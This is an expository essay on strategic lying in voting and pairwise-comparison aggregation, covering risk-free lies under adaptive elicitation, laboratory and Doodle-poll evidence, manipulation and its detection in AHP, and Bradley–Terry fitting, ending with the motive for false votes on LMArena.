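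On the hiring committee, only a and b can still win. Voter 3 has already compared them, and voters 1 and 2 have no questions left to answer, so the centre has to ask voter 3 about one of the other five pairs.

She would answer three of the comparisons honestly: b against c, b against d, and c against d. For example, if she lied and said c≻b, the closest ranking that fits this answer would be c≻b≻a≻d, which leaves b and a just as close as before. But these three answers don't show whether she ranks a last, so they can't settle the election. The centre must eventually ask her to compare a with c or d, and she will lie. If she says c≻a and then d≻a, and is honest about the rest, b wins. If she has already said c≻d, she only needs to lie once, by saying d≻a, because the centre infers c≻a from those two answers.

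The centre could have avoided this by questioning voter 3 first. Before voters 1 and 2 answer anything, all four options can win whatever she says, so all six of her comparisons are safe. Voters 1 and 2 already rank a first, and any risk-free lies they told later could only help a. But the centre does not know in advance whose lies would matter, and the definition of a careful centre does not specify whom to question early.

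A query is not always safe when neither option can win. In their 2015 experiments, Naamani-Dery and colleagues let one version of the careful centre ask such queries. Voter 3 would answer honestly about c and d, but another voter might not. Suppose a voter holds c≻a≻d≻b and only a and b can win. If the centre asks her about c and d, she can answer d≻c and adopt a≻d≻c≻b, which widens the gap between a and b from two places to three. The 2019 definition counts a query as safe only if both options can win.

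### If voters take risks

A voter who accepts some risk may lie even when answering a safe query. In the earlier Borda example with three options and a lottery for ties, voter 3 gained 1 by falsely saying c≻a if voter 2 held a≻b≻c, but lost 2 if voter 2 held c≻a≻b.

If voter 2 has not yet answered any queries, all three options can win and the query about a and c is safe. A voter who avoids all risk answers honestly, but one who maximises her expected value lies if she thinks voter 2 is more than two thirds likely to hold a≻b≻c.

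Surugue and Destercke (2026), in *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty*, describe several attitudes to risk, though for plurality voting. Under their pessimistic rule, a voter lies only if the lie can help and its worst expected result is not a loss. If she knows which situations are possible but not how likely they are, this rule is the same as local dominance. Another rule gives weight α to the worst case and 1 − α to the best. In the Borda example, a voter who follows this rule will lie if α is below one third.

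The theorem would still identify the risk-free lies, but it would no longer predict everything these voters do, and the careful centre would lose its guarantee.

### If voters know more, or less

Even cautious voters may lie more often if they have better information. *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* (2014) gives each voter a parameter that measures how uncertain she is about the state of the election. As her uncertainty falls, she can rule out more of the situations in which a lie would hurt her. When it reaches zero, she gives her best response to what she sees.

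The centre could try to remove the risk-free lies by keeping the list secret. Besides the result for voters with no information, Conitzer and colleagues note that under most rules a voter who knows only the current winner has no risk-free lie either. *Strategic Voting with Incomplete Information* also identifies combinations of voting rules and information that rule out manipulation. But secrecy may be hard to maintain, because voters can share what they know, somebody may leak the results, and the queries can reveal who is in contention.

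### If voters look ahead or expect others to lie

The voters in the model also react only to the current list and don't consider how others will respond to their lies. Naamani-Dery and colleagues defend this assumption by citing experiments in which people reason only a few steps about what others will do, and an analysis suggesting that many people don't reason about others' actions at all.

Foresight alone would not make safe queries fail, because a voter who reverses two possible winners always risks that the others have left those two tied, however carefully she plans her later answers. But foresight would show her that an honest answer can limit how she lies later. Suppose the centre had asked voter 3 about a and c while c could still win. She would have said a≻c, and after c dropped out she could have put only d between b and a. The result would have been a 7–7 tie, which a wins. A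 voter who foresaw this might lie about c early, but only if she were willing to risk electing c.

The theorem assumes that the other voters are honest, but it only needs their answers not to depend on hers. The list covers every ranking they could still report, true or false, so a risk-free lie stays risk-free even if they lie too. The guarantee can fail if they react to her answer, because it may then change which options remain on the list and which queries the centre asks next.

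One voter's lie can also prevent another's. Suppose voter 1 has said that a is better than each of the others but has not yet compared b with c or d. The list is still a and b. If the centre now asks voter 1 about b and c, she can protect a by saying c≻b, at no risk to herself. Then b can reach at most 6 points, which a already has, and a wins ties, so the election ends before voter 3 can lie.

The list limits the damage when several voters lie at once. In the nine-voter example under the Kemeny rule, two camps each used c to hurt the other's favourite, and c won although seven of the nine voters liked it least. In this model, cautious voters use c this way only after it has left the list, when no combination of answers can elect it. If the two camps gambled while c was still on the list, they could still elect it.

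## How often do such lies change the winner?

Naamani-Dery and colleagues tested their lying algorithm in simulated elections, using real people's rankings as the voters' true preferences. They compared the winners with and without lying. When the centre chose its queries at random, lying changed the winner in 9% to 16% of elections, depending on the data.

Every election used the Borda rule and had between 4 and 100 voters, drawn at random from one of four collections of rankings. For each setting, the researchers drew 20 electorates and ran 40 elections with each, 800 in all. The centre picked queries either at random or by the score-guided method of always asking about the option that currently has the most points. The centre was either careful, as defined earlier, or naive, meaning it ignored the possibility of lying. Voters lied whenever the algorithm found a risk-free lie.

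| Data | Options | Rankings in the collection | Queries answered falsely (average) | Winner changed (random queries, naive centre) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 10 | 5,000 | 0.3% | 9% |
| T-shirts | 11 | 30 | 0.3% | 16% |
| Courses, 2003 | 8 | 146 | 0.3% | 11% |
| Courses, 2004 | 7 | 153 | 0.5% | 13% |

The average rates of false answers cover both kinds of centre and both ways of choosing queries. The highest rate in any setting was 1.14%, when four voters answered random queries about the 2004 courses.

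### Is the threat small?

Naamani-Dery and colleagues conclude that lying is not a big threat and that publishing the list of possible winners is "quite safe", because voters rarely lie and their lies rarely change the winner.

Even a low share of false answers can mean a lie or two per election, because each election involves many queries. With ten voters and ten options, there are 450 possible queries. If the centre asked all of them, a rate of 0.3% would mean 1.35 lies per election. The same calculation gives 1.65 lies for the T-shirts and about one for each set of courses. The true number may be lower, because the centre skips pairs it can infer and stops early. It may also be higher, because voters lied more than average when the queries were random. If a small election contains only one or two lies and the winner changes in about one election in eight, a single lie must often be enough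 to change the winner.

This fits the theory, in which opportunities to lie arise only after some options have dropped out. The share of false answers therefore mostly reflects how seldom a voter gets such an opportunity, and is a poor measure of how much she can affect the result when she gets one.

How often the winner changes depends heavily on the number of voters. In their 2015 experiments, which used only the sushi data, Naamani-Dery and colleagues found these results with ten voters:

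| Winner changed, out of 800 runs | Score-guided queries | Random queries |
|---|---|---|
| Naive centre | 4.25% (34 runs) | 15% (120 runs) |
| Careful centre | 0.37% (3 runs) | 0.37% (3 runs) |

With 50 to 250 voters, lying never changed the winner. This is probably because each lie moves only a few points, while the winner's lead tends to grow with the number of voters when they come from the same population. Fewer lies are probably not the reason, since 0.3% of the 4,500 pairs in an election with 100 voters would be 13 or 14 lies.

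The researchers' conclusion therefore seems right for large electorates but less convincing for a hiring committee, their opening example. If ten members behaved like the simulated voters, lies would change about one appointment in seven unless the centre was careful.

These percentages are also less certain than they would be from 800 independent runs, because the runs reuse only 20 electorates. All 120 changed winners could come from three electorates in which lying changed the winner in every run. Another 20 electorates might give noticeably different percentages.

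Neither version of the paper specifies whether the honest and dishonest elections used the same order of queries. The order does not affect who wins when voters are honest, because ties go to the alphabetically earlier option, so any change of winner must come from the lies. The order could affect comparisons of the number of queries, since a lucky sequence can end an election early.

### Does caution cost extra queries?

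With score-guided queries, elections took longer when voters lied. Naamani-Dery and colleagues suggest that false answers keep options on the list that honest answers would have eliminated. With random queries, elections were shorter when voters lied. The careful centre with lying voters needed the fewest queries on three of the four datasets, and the naive centre with lying voters needed the fewest on the sushi data. In 2015 the researchers called this result surprising and said it needed further investigation.

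The researchers conclude that voters lie less often to a careful centre, but that such a centre has to ask more queries. With score-guided queries, however, they found no significant difference in length between elections run by careful and naive centres. The significant difference was between elections with honest voters and those with lying voters, so the extra queries seem to come from the lies.

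Caution worked less well with score-guided queries in the 2019 experiments. Few queries are both safe and about the current leader, so the centre runs out of them sooner and has to ask a risky one. Voters lied least often when a careful centre chose at random among all the safe queries.

The experiments measure damage only by whether the winner changes. A risk-free lie often works by misplacing an option that can no longer win, and this could badly distort a full ranking. In the earlier example with eleven options, the voter moved her true favourite, x, from first place to seventh. Nobody has measured how such lies would affect a group's full ranking.

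### People voting under the Borda rule

The simulated voters find every risk-free lie and never take a risk. Real people do neither, as Kube and Puppe (2008) found in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?* They put 144 people into committees of three, which chose among four options by the Borda rule. Each person's payment depended on the winner. One member of each committee held a≻b≻c≻d and knew that the others held b≻a≻c≻d and c≻b≻a≻d. The others knew only their own preferences. If they voted honestly, the informed member could choose between results like these:

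| Informed member's ballot | Scores of a, b, c, d | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| a≻b≻c≻d (honest) | 6, 7, 5, 0 | b |
| a≻d≻c≻b | 6, 5, 5, 2 | a |
| b≻a≻c≻d | 5, 8, 5, 0 | b |

The informed member earned €1.50 more if *a* won instead of *b*. Yet when informed members knew only the others' preferences, just 11% of them in one version of the experiment and 17% in another cast a ballot that would have made *a* the winner. When they could also see the others' ballots, 50% and 52%, respectively, of those who could get a better winner by lying did so. The two versions differed in how equally each result divided the money, which had no significant effect.

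Still, only 31% of the informed members' ballots were honest. When they could not see the others' ballots, 47% ranked b above their own favourite, a. Many said they wanted to avoid c or d. If the others voted honestly, this lie increased b's lead from one point to three but did not change the winner.

The careful centre would treat a query about a and b as safe because both could win, but nearly half of these people reversed that pair. They were casting whole ballots and knew more about the other voters than a list of possible winners would have told them, so the rate might differ in adaptive elicitation. Still, the experiment shows that some people lie about two serious contenders.

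Not every false ballot was strategic. Among members who knew only their own preferences, about 25% voted dishonestly, although they lacked the information to lie usefully. Kube and Puppe then ran a version with 96 new people in which nobody knew anyone else's preferences, and found a similar rate among those in the same two roles. The researchers suspect that people who come to take part in an experiment want to do more than state their preferences. Counting every false ballot would therefore overestimate strategic lying.

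### When voters learn from earlier results

Lying was more common, and did more damage, in an experiment where people voted repeatedly. In *The Problem of the Divided Majority* (Granic, 2016), 112 people voted under the Borda rule in groups of seven. Each group held eight elections in a row with the same preferences and saw the result each time. Everyone completed three such series, each in a new group.

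In each group of seven, two voters ranked the options a≻d≻c≻b, three ranked them b≻d≻c≻a and two ranked them c≻d≻a≻b. Option d was everyone's second choice and the Condorcet winner. If all seven voted honestly, d would win with 14 points, against 11 for c, 9 for b and 8 for a.

When voters knew the whole group's preferences, 42% of ballots were honest, and option d, which would have won if everyone had voted honestly, won 73% of the elections. When voters knew only their own preferences, the figures were 47% and 72%. Dishonest ballots therefore changed the winner in more than a quarter of the elections in both cases.

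The lies might have done more damage if they had all favoured d or all opposed it. On 22% to 24% of ballots, voters kept their favourite first but moved their least favourite option up from last place, and more than half of these ballots put d last. On another 19% to 25%, voters moved their favourite down to second place, and nearly all of these ballots put d first. Sixty of the 112 participants used both tactics, voting against d at some times and for it at others, depending on earlier results.

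One likely reason for the difference between the experiments is that Kube and Puppe did not tell people any results until the end. Granic gave voters regular feedback, as a centre does when it publishes a list of possible winners after every answer. The comparison is loose because the two experiments also used different preferences and group sizes.

When lying changes the winner, the new winner can be better or worse for the group. In Granic's experiment, d also gave the group the highest total payment, so lying could only reduce the total. On a scale from 0 for the worst option to 1 for d, groups averaged 0.83. Lehtinen (2007), in *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men*, found that the welfare gain from strategic voting described earlier also occurs under the Borda rule, even when voters have unreliable information or only some kinds of voter are strategic. The gain was especially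 large when some groups of voters had systematically stronger preferences than others.

The Borda rule may also lead to more lying than other rules. *Voting systems and strategic manipulation* (Bassi, 2015) compared it with plurality and approval voting in the laboratory. Plurality produced the most honest votes and the most votes that were the best response to the situation. Borda produced the fewest of both, which suggests that people often lied without gaining from it.

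### People choosing between two options at a time

Voters seem to need practice before they lie in a series of pairwise votes. Eckel and Holt (1989), in *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments*, studied committees that made a fixed sequence of choices between two options. Members at first voted without looking ahead, but strategic voting became more common with experience. Keeping preferences the same from one meeting to the next encouraged it more than telling members how many of them held each preference. *Results on Sophisticated Voting in an Experimental Setting* reports laboratory votes on a simplified agenda, in which many voters did not look ahead.

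This suggests that members of a committee that meets once would lie less than members of one that meets every month. Experience may also teach people to defend themselves. Béhue, Favardin and Lepelley (2009), in *La manipulation stratégique des règles de vote*, found laboratory evidence that voters react to the threat of manipulation by others. The simulated voters never do this, so the simulations cannot show whether such reactions would cancel the effect of the first lies or add to the damage.

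In these agenda experiments, the whole committee votes on each pair, whereas adaptive elicitation sends each query to a single voter, who may find it harder to predict how her answer will affect the result.

### What happens in Doodle polls

Evidence from outside the laboratory is much harder to interpret, because researchers rarely know what people truly prefer. In *Strategic Voting Behavior in Doodle Polls*, Zou, Meir and Parkes (2015) analysed polls that Americans used to schedule events in the summer of 2011. Respondents marked the times they could attend. They could see earlier answers in the 345,297 open polls but not in the 7,390 hidden ones.

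People approved 53% of the proposed times in open polls and 39% in hidden ones. The additional approvals went mainly to times that were already very popular or very unpopular. For example, among eleventh respondents who approved a time that all ten earlier respondents had approved, those in open polls approved 20% of the times with only one earlier approval, compared with 9% in hidden polls. For times with five earlier approvals, the figures were 51% in open polls and 66% in hidden ones.

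Zou and colleagues explain the extra approvals for popular times as cooperation, or as a wish for a time when many people can come. They think people approve unpopular times to appear flexible, knowing that those times are unlikely to win. Approving an unpopular time for this reason resembles the risk-free lies in the simulations, which also use options with little chance of winning for another purpose. However, the extra approvals are not misreports in the sense used here, because in the model Zou and colleagues propose, nobody approves a time she likes less than one she rejects.

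The comparison also assumes that organisers use open and hidden polls for similar events. Organisers choose the kind of poll, so part of the difference may come from the events or the groups. The study shows that people answer differently when they can see earlier answers, but it can't show how many lie to get a better result.

### From simulated voters to real ones

No study appears to have observed people lying in adaptive pairwise elicitation. The closest evidence comes from people who cast whole ballots, vote on a fixed agenda or revise their votes. *Reaching Consensus Under a Deadline* (2019) describes an experiment in which Meir and colleagues studied people revising their votes in repeated online plurality voting. They sorted the voters into three types, only one of which voted strategically.

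Lies could change the winner more or less often in a real committee than in the simulations. If real voters took half of their opportunities to lie, as in Kube and Puppe's experiment with visible ballots, the share of ten-voter sushi elections in which lies changed the winner might fall from 15% to 7% or 8%, assuming that most of those changes depended on a single lie. But real voters also tell risky or mistaken lies that the simulated voters never would, and in Granic's experiment dishonest ballots changed the winner more often than in any of the four simulated datasets.

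## What if voters also say how much better one option is?

A pairwise query records which option a voter prefers but not how strongly. In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty introduced in 1977, voters report both. Szybowski, Kułakowski and Ernst (2023), in *Almost optimal manipulation of a pair of alternatives*, list uses of AHP in construction, military science, the oil industry and many other fields. The AHP literature calls the voters experts and usually assumes they are honest. But an expert who can state the strength of her preference can also exaggerate it, and she can gain from this even when there are only two options.

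### From ratios to weights

For each pair, the expert states a ratio between 1/9 and 9. A ratio of 3 for x over y means that she thinks x is three times better, which implies a ratio of 1/3 for y over x. A ratio of 1 means that the two are equally good. The centre enters the ratios in a matrix with one row and one column for each option. This is the matrix of an expert who thinks that x is twice as good as y, and y three times as good as z:

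| | x | y | z | Geometric mean of the row | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2.29 | 0.6 |
| y | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 0.3 |
| z | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.1 |

The centre takes the geometric mean of each row (the nth root of the product of its n entries) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. These are the options' weights, which determine the ranking. Saaty's method uses the matrix's principal eigenvector instead, which gives the same weights when the judgments are consistent.

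The judgments above are consistent because 2 × 3 = 6. Saaty's consistency index measures how far a matrix departs from this ideal:

CI = (λ − n)/(n − 1)

Here n is the number of options and λ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which equals n if the judgments are perfectly consistent and is larger otherwise. If the expert had said x was 4 times better than z instead of 6, CI would be 0.01. If she had said x and z were equally good, CI would be 0.18. Saaty proposed rejecting any matrix whose CI is more than a tenth of the average CI for random matrices of the same size. Strada and Kułakowski (2022), in *Manipulation of individual judgments in the quantitative pairwise comparisons method*, note that this threshold is arbitrary and that some researchers question it, and they accept a CI of up to 0.1 in their experiments.

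To combine several experts, the centre takes the geometric mean of their ratios for each pair and calculates the weights from the combined matrix.

### How exaggeration works

Suppose three experts compare x and y and honestly give ratios of 2, 2 and 1/3 for x over y. The geometric mean is 1.10, so x leads. If the third expert says 1/9 instead, the mean falls to 0.76 and y leads.

In a majority vote between two options, she couldn't gain by lying, because her honest answer already supports y. Here she names the option she prefers and lies only about how strongly she prefers it. She doesn't have to go to the end of the scale, since a ratio of 1/4 would produce a tie and 1/5 would put y ahead.

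She can work this out from very little information. Brunelli's *A study on the anonymity of pairwise comparisons in group decision making* examines how an expert who knows her own judgments and the group's can infer ranges for everyone else's. In this example, she needs only the product of the other two ratios. If the centre announces a provisional result of 1.10, she can calculate that this product is 4, so any ratio below 1/4 will do. A centre that publishes provisional results and then allows revisions therefore lets her calculate exactly how much to exaggerate.

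The other two experts can exaggerate too. If they both say 9 and she says 1/9, the mean is 2.08 and x leads again. When everyone goes to the end of the scale, the option with more supporters always leads, and the ratios no longer show strength of preference. With three or more options, the geometric mean ranks them exactly by Borda score, since each win multiplies an option's row by 9 and each loss divides it by 9. Even without exaggeration, the results may be similar to those of a voting rule. In simulations, Matsumura and Sasaki (2022), in *Can simple voting rules approximate the group AHP?*, found that some voting rules approximate the AHP result fairly well under certain conditions.

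Requiring consistent judgments limits this behaviour somewhat. An expert who says that x is 9 times better than y, y 9 times better than z and x 9 times better than z has a consistency index (CI) of 0.28, because the first two judgments imply that x is 81 times better than z. To exaggerate consistently, she has to rate the best option at most 9 times better than the worst.

A single expert also has less influence in a larger group. An expert who switches from 9 to 1/9 changes the group's ratio by a factor of 4.3 if there are three experts, but by only 1.25 if there are twenty. With five options, an expert in a group of twenty can change the ratio by a factor of up to 1.42, because she can also misreport how x and y compare with the other three.

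### When is honesty the best report?

In *Strategic manipulation in group decisions with pairwise comparisons*, Sasaki (2023) models the group decision as a game in which each expert cares about the outcome and chooses which judgments to submit. He proves that honesty can be a dominant strategy "only in very limited situations" and that it is often weakly dominated, meaning that some false report never gives the expert a worse result than honesty and sometimes gives her a better one.

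Suppose there are only two options, x and y, and an expert whose true ratio for x over y is 1/3 wants y to lead. Lowering her reported ratio can never help x, so reporting 1/9 makes y lead whenever a milder report would, and sometimes when a milder report would not. Reporting 1/9 therefore weakly dominates reporting 1/3. Honesty is a dominant strategy for an expert who wants y to lead only if her true ratio is 1/9.

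If she instead wants the group's ratio to be as close as possible to her own, she has no dominant strategy. Suppose her true ratio is 1/3 and the other two experts both say 1/9. If she is honest, the group's ratio is 0.16, which she finds too extreme. She can bring it to exactly 1/3 by saying 3, but then she has to claim that x is the better option. If the others had both said 2, her best report would have been 1/9, so no single report is best in both situations. Again, honesty is dominant only for experts whose true ratio is at one end of the scale.

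### How few judgments must a liar change?

An expert can lie more subtly by changing only a few judgments. Strada and Kułakowski look for the fewest judgments she must change to move one option above another in her own ranking while keeping her matrix acceptably consistent. In their model, an outsider bribes her, paying for each change. The same calculation works for an expert who lies for her own reasons and wants to change as few judgments as possible.

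Their first algorithm copies the rival's judgments. In one example with four options, a, b, c and d, the expert thinks c is by far the worst but wants to place it above b, the best. She claims that c is 1.2 times as good as b. Then, one comparison at a time, she sets c's ratio against another option to 1.2 times b's ratio against that option.

| | Weight of a | Weight of b | Weight of c | Weight of d | CI |
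|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest judgments | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.142 |
| After changing c against b | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.448 |
| After also changing c against d | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.378 |
| After also changing c against a | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.045 |

If she makes only some of the changes her lie requires, her matrix is very inconsistent, but if she makes them all, it is more consistent than her honest one. A centre that accepted only matrices with a CI of at most 0.1 would have rejected her honest judgments and accepted the false ones.

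The second algorithm starts from the weights the liar wants and constructs the perfectly consistent matrix that would produce them. It replaces her honest judgments with entries from this matrix, beginning with those that differ most, until c overtakes b. In the same example it needs four changes instead of three, but it reduces CI to 0.006. In simulations, this algorithm nearly always produced an acceptable matrix if the honest matrix had a CI of at most 0.15. The copying algorithm became less reliable as the number of options grew.

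Both algorithms rely on the assumption that raising an option's ratios raises its weight. *On the monotonicity of the eigenvector method* (Csató and Petróczy, 2020) shows that this is always true of the geometric mean but not of Saaty's eigenvector method. The exceptions offer little protection against manipulation, since Strada and Kułakowski obtained similar results with both methods.

Szybowski and colleagues ask instead how small the changes can be. There is no smallest change that reverses two options, because once they are tied, any further change in the same direction, however tiny, reverses them. So they look for the smallest change that produces a tie, measured by the squared differences between the logarithms of the ratios. If x's weight is four times y's, the liar divides her ratio for x over y by 4, halves x's ratios over all other options and doubles y's. In general, if x's weight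 is r times y's, she uses r in place of 4 and √r in place of 2. Before rescaling, the other options' weights stay the same, and x and y both end up with the geometric mean of their old weights.

Szybowski and colleagues also propose an index of how easy a manipulation is, which is the average size of these changes. Every change depends only on r, so the index depends only on the gap between the two weights and the number of options. A centre can use it to find which pairs in an expert's ranking small lies could reverse. However, the method ignores the limits of the scale, so a liar whose honest ratios are near 1/9 or 9 may need a different combination of changes.

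An expert may also want to help an option without openly saying that it is better than its rival. Oletsky and Dosyn consider this case in *Some Ways of Counteracting Possible Manipulations Within the AHP*. Suppose she truthfully says that x is twice as good as y, but claims that x is no better than z and that y is five times better than z. These answers give y a higher weight than x. A consistency check works well against this lie because her direct comparison of x and y contradicts the weights, and CI is 0.31 in this example.

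### Why inconsistency is a weak sign of lying

Kułakowski, Szybowski and colleagues (2023), in *Towards secure judgments aggregation in AHP*, make the best case for treating inconsistency as suspicious. With many options, little time and questions in random order, an expert who has not seen the options in advance will find it hard to invent answers that fit together. They therefore expect a liar to be less consistent than average, but concede that an expert can be perfectly consistent and completely dishonest.

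An expert with time to prepare can do this without any special algorithm. She writes down a false weight for each option, say 6 for y, 3 for z and 2 for x, and answers every query with the ratio of the two options' weights, which makes her matrix perfectly consistent. Strada and Kułakowski therefore recommend preventing contact between experts and outsiders during the process, and giving experts neither too much nor too little time.

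Honest experts are often inconsistent, partly for reasons the centre controls. According to *Stability of Ranking-dependent Pair-wise Comparison Patterns in the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026), experts judge pairs far apart in their ranking more reliably than pairs close together, and they are more consistent if the centre presents the most different pairs first. The same honest expert could therefore look more or less suspicious depending on the order of the questions.

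A low index does not guarantee thoughtful answers either. *Inconsistency in the analytic hierarchy process under data uncertainties* (2026) gives formulas for the share of random matrices that would pass a given threshold. If 5% would pass, a centre with 40 experts has to accept that up to two of them may have answered at random. The paper proposes adjusting the threshold to the number of experts. Kazibudzki (2022), in *On estimation of priority vectors derived from inconsistent pairwise comparison matrices*, calls the link between consistent judgments and accurate weights a "purely heuristic assumption".

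### Giving suspect experts less weight

Kułakowski and colleagues reduce the influence of experts who look suspicious, without excluding anyone. Their first method measures how far each expert's weights are from the group's. Influence falls linearly with that distance, so the closest expert gets the most and the furthest gets the least. Their second method does the same with inconsistency, and their third averages the two.

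In their main example, six experts prefer option 1 to option 2, and their combined judgments give the options weights of 0.37 and 0.31. A dishonest organiser then adds two experts who lobby for option 2, which takes the lead by 0.33 to 0.27. When the most influential expert counts five times as much as the least influential, the distance method restores option 1's lead, at 0.327 to 0.317. The inconsistency method also restores it. The two lobbyists have CIs of about 0.05, which would pass an ordinary threshold of 0.1 but are well above those of the other six experts, all below 0.016.

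The researchers then simulated 4,000 decisions with 20 experts and five to seven options each. An attacker bribed the leading option's strongest supporters, one after another, until the runner-up won. Each bribed expert gave the runner-up a ratio of 9 over every other option and the leader a ratio of 1/9. One to three bribes were usually enough, and the attack always succeeded against ordinary aggregation. These are the results for groups with an average CI of at most 0.1:

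| Influence depends on | Original winner restored | Whole ranking restored | Ranking changed when everyone was honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the group | 89% | 86% | 8% |
| Inconsistency | 85% | 83% | 6% |
| Both | 88% | 86% | 5% |

The last column shows the harm the defence does when nobody is lying. If disturbing an honest ranking is as bad as failing to repair a manipulated one, the combined method does more good than harm only when more than about one decision in nineteen is attacked.

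The simulation also favours the defence. All the honest experts' matrices are random variations on the same underlying weights, so an expert who disagrees strongly with the group is almost certainly lying. The attack is also easy to spot because the bribed experts turn against an option they had strongly supported. A voter who lies for her own benefit would usually exaggerate a view she already holds, which probably makes her harder to identify.

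### What happens to an honest minority?

Kułakowski and colleagues justify the distance method by arguing that honest and competent experts should mostly agree, so outliers are probably dishonest or incompetent. This is reasonable if the experts are estimating something with a correct answer, such as the safety of a plant, but much less so if they disagree about what matters, as members of a hiring committee often do.

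If the two lobbyists in the main example had been sincere, the calculation would be the same. Their combined share of the influence would still fall from 25% to 9%, and option 2 would lose a decision it would have won if every expert had counted equally.

In the example with ratios of 2, 2 and 1/3, the distance method with a ratio of 5 to 1 gives the third expert one eleventh of the influence instead of one third. If everyone is honest, the group's ratio for x over y is then 1.70 instead of 1.10. If she says 1/9, it is 1.54. Her lie is almost useless, but only because the method gives her very little influence whether or not she lies. The method also always gives someone the lowest influence, even in a group whose members nearly agree.

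Experts who know about the method have new reasons to lie. An expert who honestly disagrees with the others can gain influence by moving her report towards the view she expects them to hold. A large enough group of liars can shift the group's average so far that the honest experts become the outliers. Kułakowski and colleagues did not simulate either kind of behaviour.

Penalties raise a similar problem, because it is difficult to penalise exaggeration without also penalising people who sincerely hold extreme views. *Penalizing strategic preference manipulation in multi-agent decision making* (Yager, 2001) modifies the function that combines the agents' preferences so that it penalises agents who try to manipulate it. As a simple illustration, suppose the centre halves the influence of any judgment stronger than 5 to 1. In the three-expert example, a report of 1/9 then no longer puts y ahead,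 but the third expert can say 1/5, which escapes the penalty and still makes y lead. An expert who sincerely believes that y is nine times better would also have more influence if she said 1/5, so the penalty gives her a new reason to lie. The centre could instead use the median ratio, which limits the effect of extreme reports without requiring the centre to judge anyone's honesty.

### Training a neural network to find lies

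In *Detection of decision-making manipulation in the pairwise comparisons method*, Strada, Ernst and colleagues (2024) tried to recognise manipulated matrices by their internal pattern. They used three attacks, each promoting a randomly chosen option. The naive attack gives that option the same high ratio over every other option. The basic attack copies the leading option's judgments and multiplies them by a random number between 1.1 and 5. The advanced attack does the same but stops as soon as the promoted option is ahead.

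The researchers generated and then manipulated 10,000 slightly inconsistent matrices for each attack and each size from five to nine options. For each attack, they trained a separate network on 80% of the matrices and tested it on the rest.

| Options | Naive attack detected | Basic attack detected | Advanced attack detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89% | 99% | 93% |
| 6 | 96% | 99% | 93% |
| 7 | 98% | about 100% | 92% |
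| 8 | 99% | about 100% | 92% |
| 9 | about 100% | 99% | 90% |

The networks performed poorly when they received only the original ratios, and standard consistency indices were not enough either. With nine options, networks that used the error in each judgment, meaning how far it departs from the ratio of the final weights, detected only 58% of the basic attacks. The approach that worked gave the network one number for every set of three options, the determinant of their three-by-three matrix, which is zero exactly when the three judgments are consistent with each other.

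This probably works because the copying in a basic attack makes every set of three that includes both the promoted option and the former leader perfectly consistent, while the rest of the matrix still contains the expert's honest inconsistencies. The overall index does not show this contrast. Strada and Kułakowski had already suggested looking for two rows in which every entry differs by the same factor. On its own, that test would also flag an honest expert who happened to be perfectly consistent, because any two of her rows differ in this way.

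The high detection rates apply to attacks that the networks were trained on. A liar who made up all her weights from the start, or added small random errors to a copied row, would not leave the same trace. The honest matrices were also artificial, and real experts may make errors that are less evenly spread.

A centre would also need to know how often the network flags honest experts, which the published detection rates do not show separately. Suppose it flags 90% of liars and 10% of honest experts. If 50 of 1,000 experts are lying, it will flag 45 liars and 95 honest experts, so about two thirds of those flagged will be innocent. A flag might justify asking an expert to explain her judgments, but it would be a poor reason to discard them.

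## What happens when comparisons are fitted to a statistical model?

In AHP, experts state how much better one option is. A centre that collects only plain pairwise answers can still estimate this if it has enough of them, because an option that beats a rival in 90% of comparisons is probably further ahead than one that wins 55%. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option x a strength s(x) and assumes that

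P(x beats y) = s(x) / (s(x) + s(y))

An option three times as strong as its rival therefore wins 75% of their comparisons. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so the centre can set one strength to 1. Many authors use the logarithms of the strengths instead, because the chance of winning then depends only on the difference between the two logarithms.

### From answers to strengths

The centre chooses the strengths that make the recorded answers most probable. As *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* explains, each option's expected number of wins must then equal its actual number of wins. The expected number is the sum of the option's fitted chances of winning each of its comparisons.

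The nine voters from the earlier examples each compare all three pairs. Three hold a≻b≻c, four hold b≻a≻c and two hold c≻a≻b, but two of the four b-supporters now falsely say that they prefer c to a.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins, honest answers | 12 | 11 | 4 |
| Fitted strength | 3.81 | 3.23 | 1 |
| Wins, after the two misreports | 10 | 11 | 6 |
| Fitted strength | 1.85 | 2.16 | 1 |

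With honest answers, the model puts a's chance of beating b at 54% and its chance of beating c at 79%. Over nine comparisons with each, that comes to 12 expected wins, as it should. After two voters lie, the model rates b strongest, although neither of them changed an answer about b. It now gives b a 54% chance of beating a, even though five of the nine voters still say they prefer a to b.

The wins in this table are Borda scores, and the model ranks the options in the same order. The two rankings always agree when the comparisons are balanced, that is, when the centre compares every pair equally often. Suppose the fitted model makes x stronger than y. Then x has a better chance than y against every other option, and a better than even chance against y, so its expected wins are higher. Its actual wins are higher too, because fitting the model makes each option's expected wins equal its actual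 wins. With balanced comparisons, a voter can therefore help her favourite by lying about its rivals, as she can under the Borda rule. The Kemeny rule was harder to manipulate in this electorate, where two liars were not enough.

If the centre fixes how often it compares each pair, the fit depends only on each option's total wins. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) notes that if three recorded answers form a cycle, reversing all three leaves the fit unchanged, since each option still has one win and one loss among them. The fitted model therefore does not reflect the cycles that cause trouble for pairwise majority.

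When the comparisons are unbalanced, some options face stronger rivals or appear more often, so win totals alone no longer determine the order. A false answer about b and c can affect a's rank because the centre fits all the strengths together.

### False votes on public leaderboards

The best-known rankings of this kind compare language models. On LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, sees replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes and publishes the resulting ranking. A high rank brings a developer publicity, users and revenue, so some people have a motive to vote falsely.

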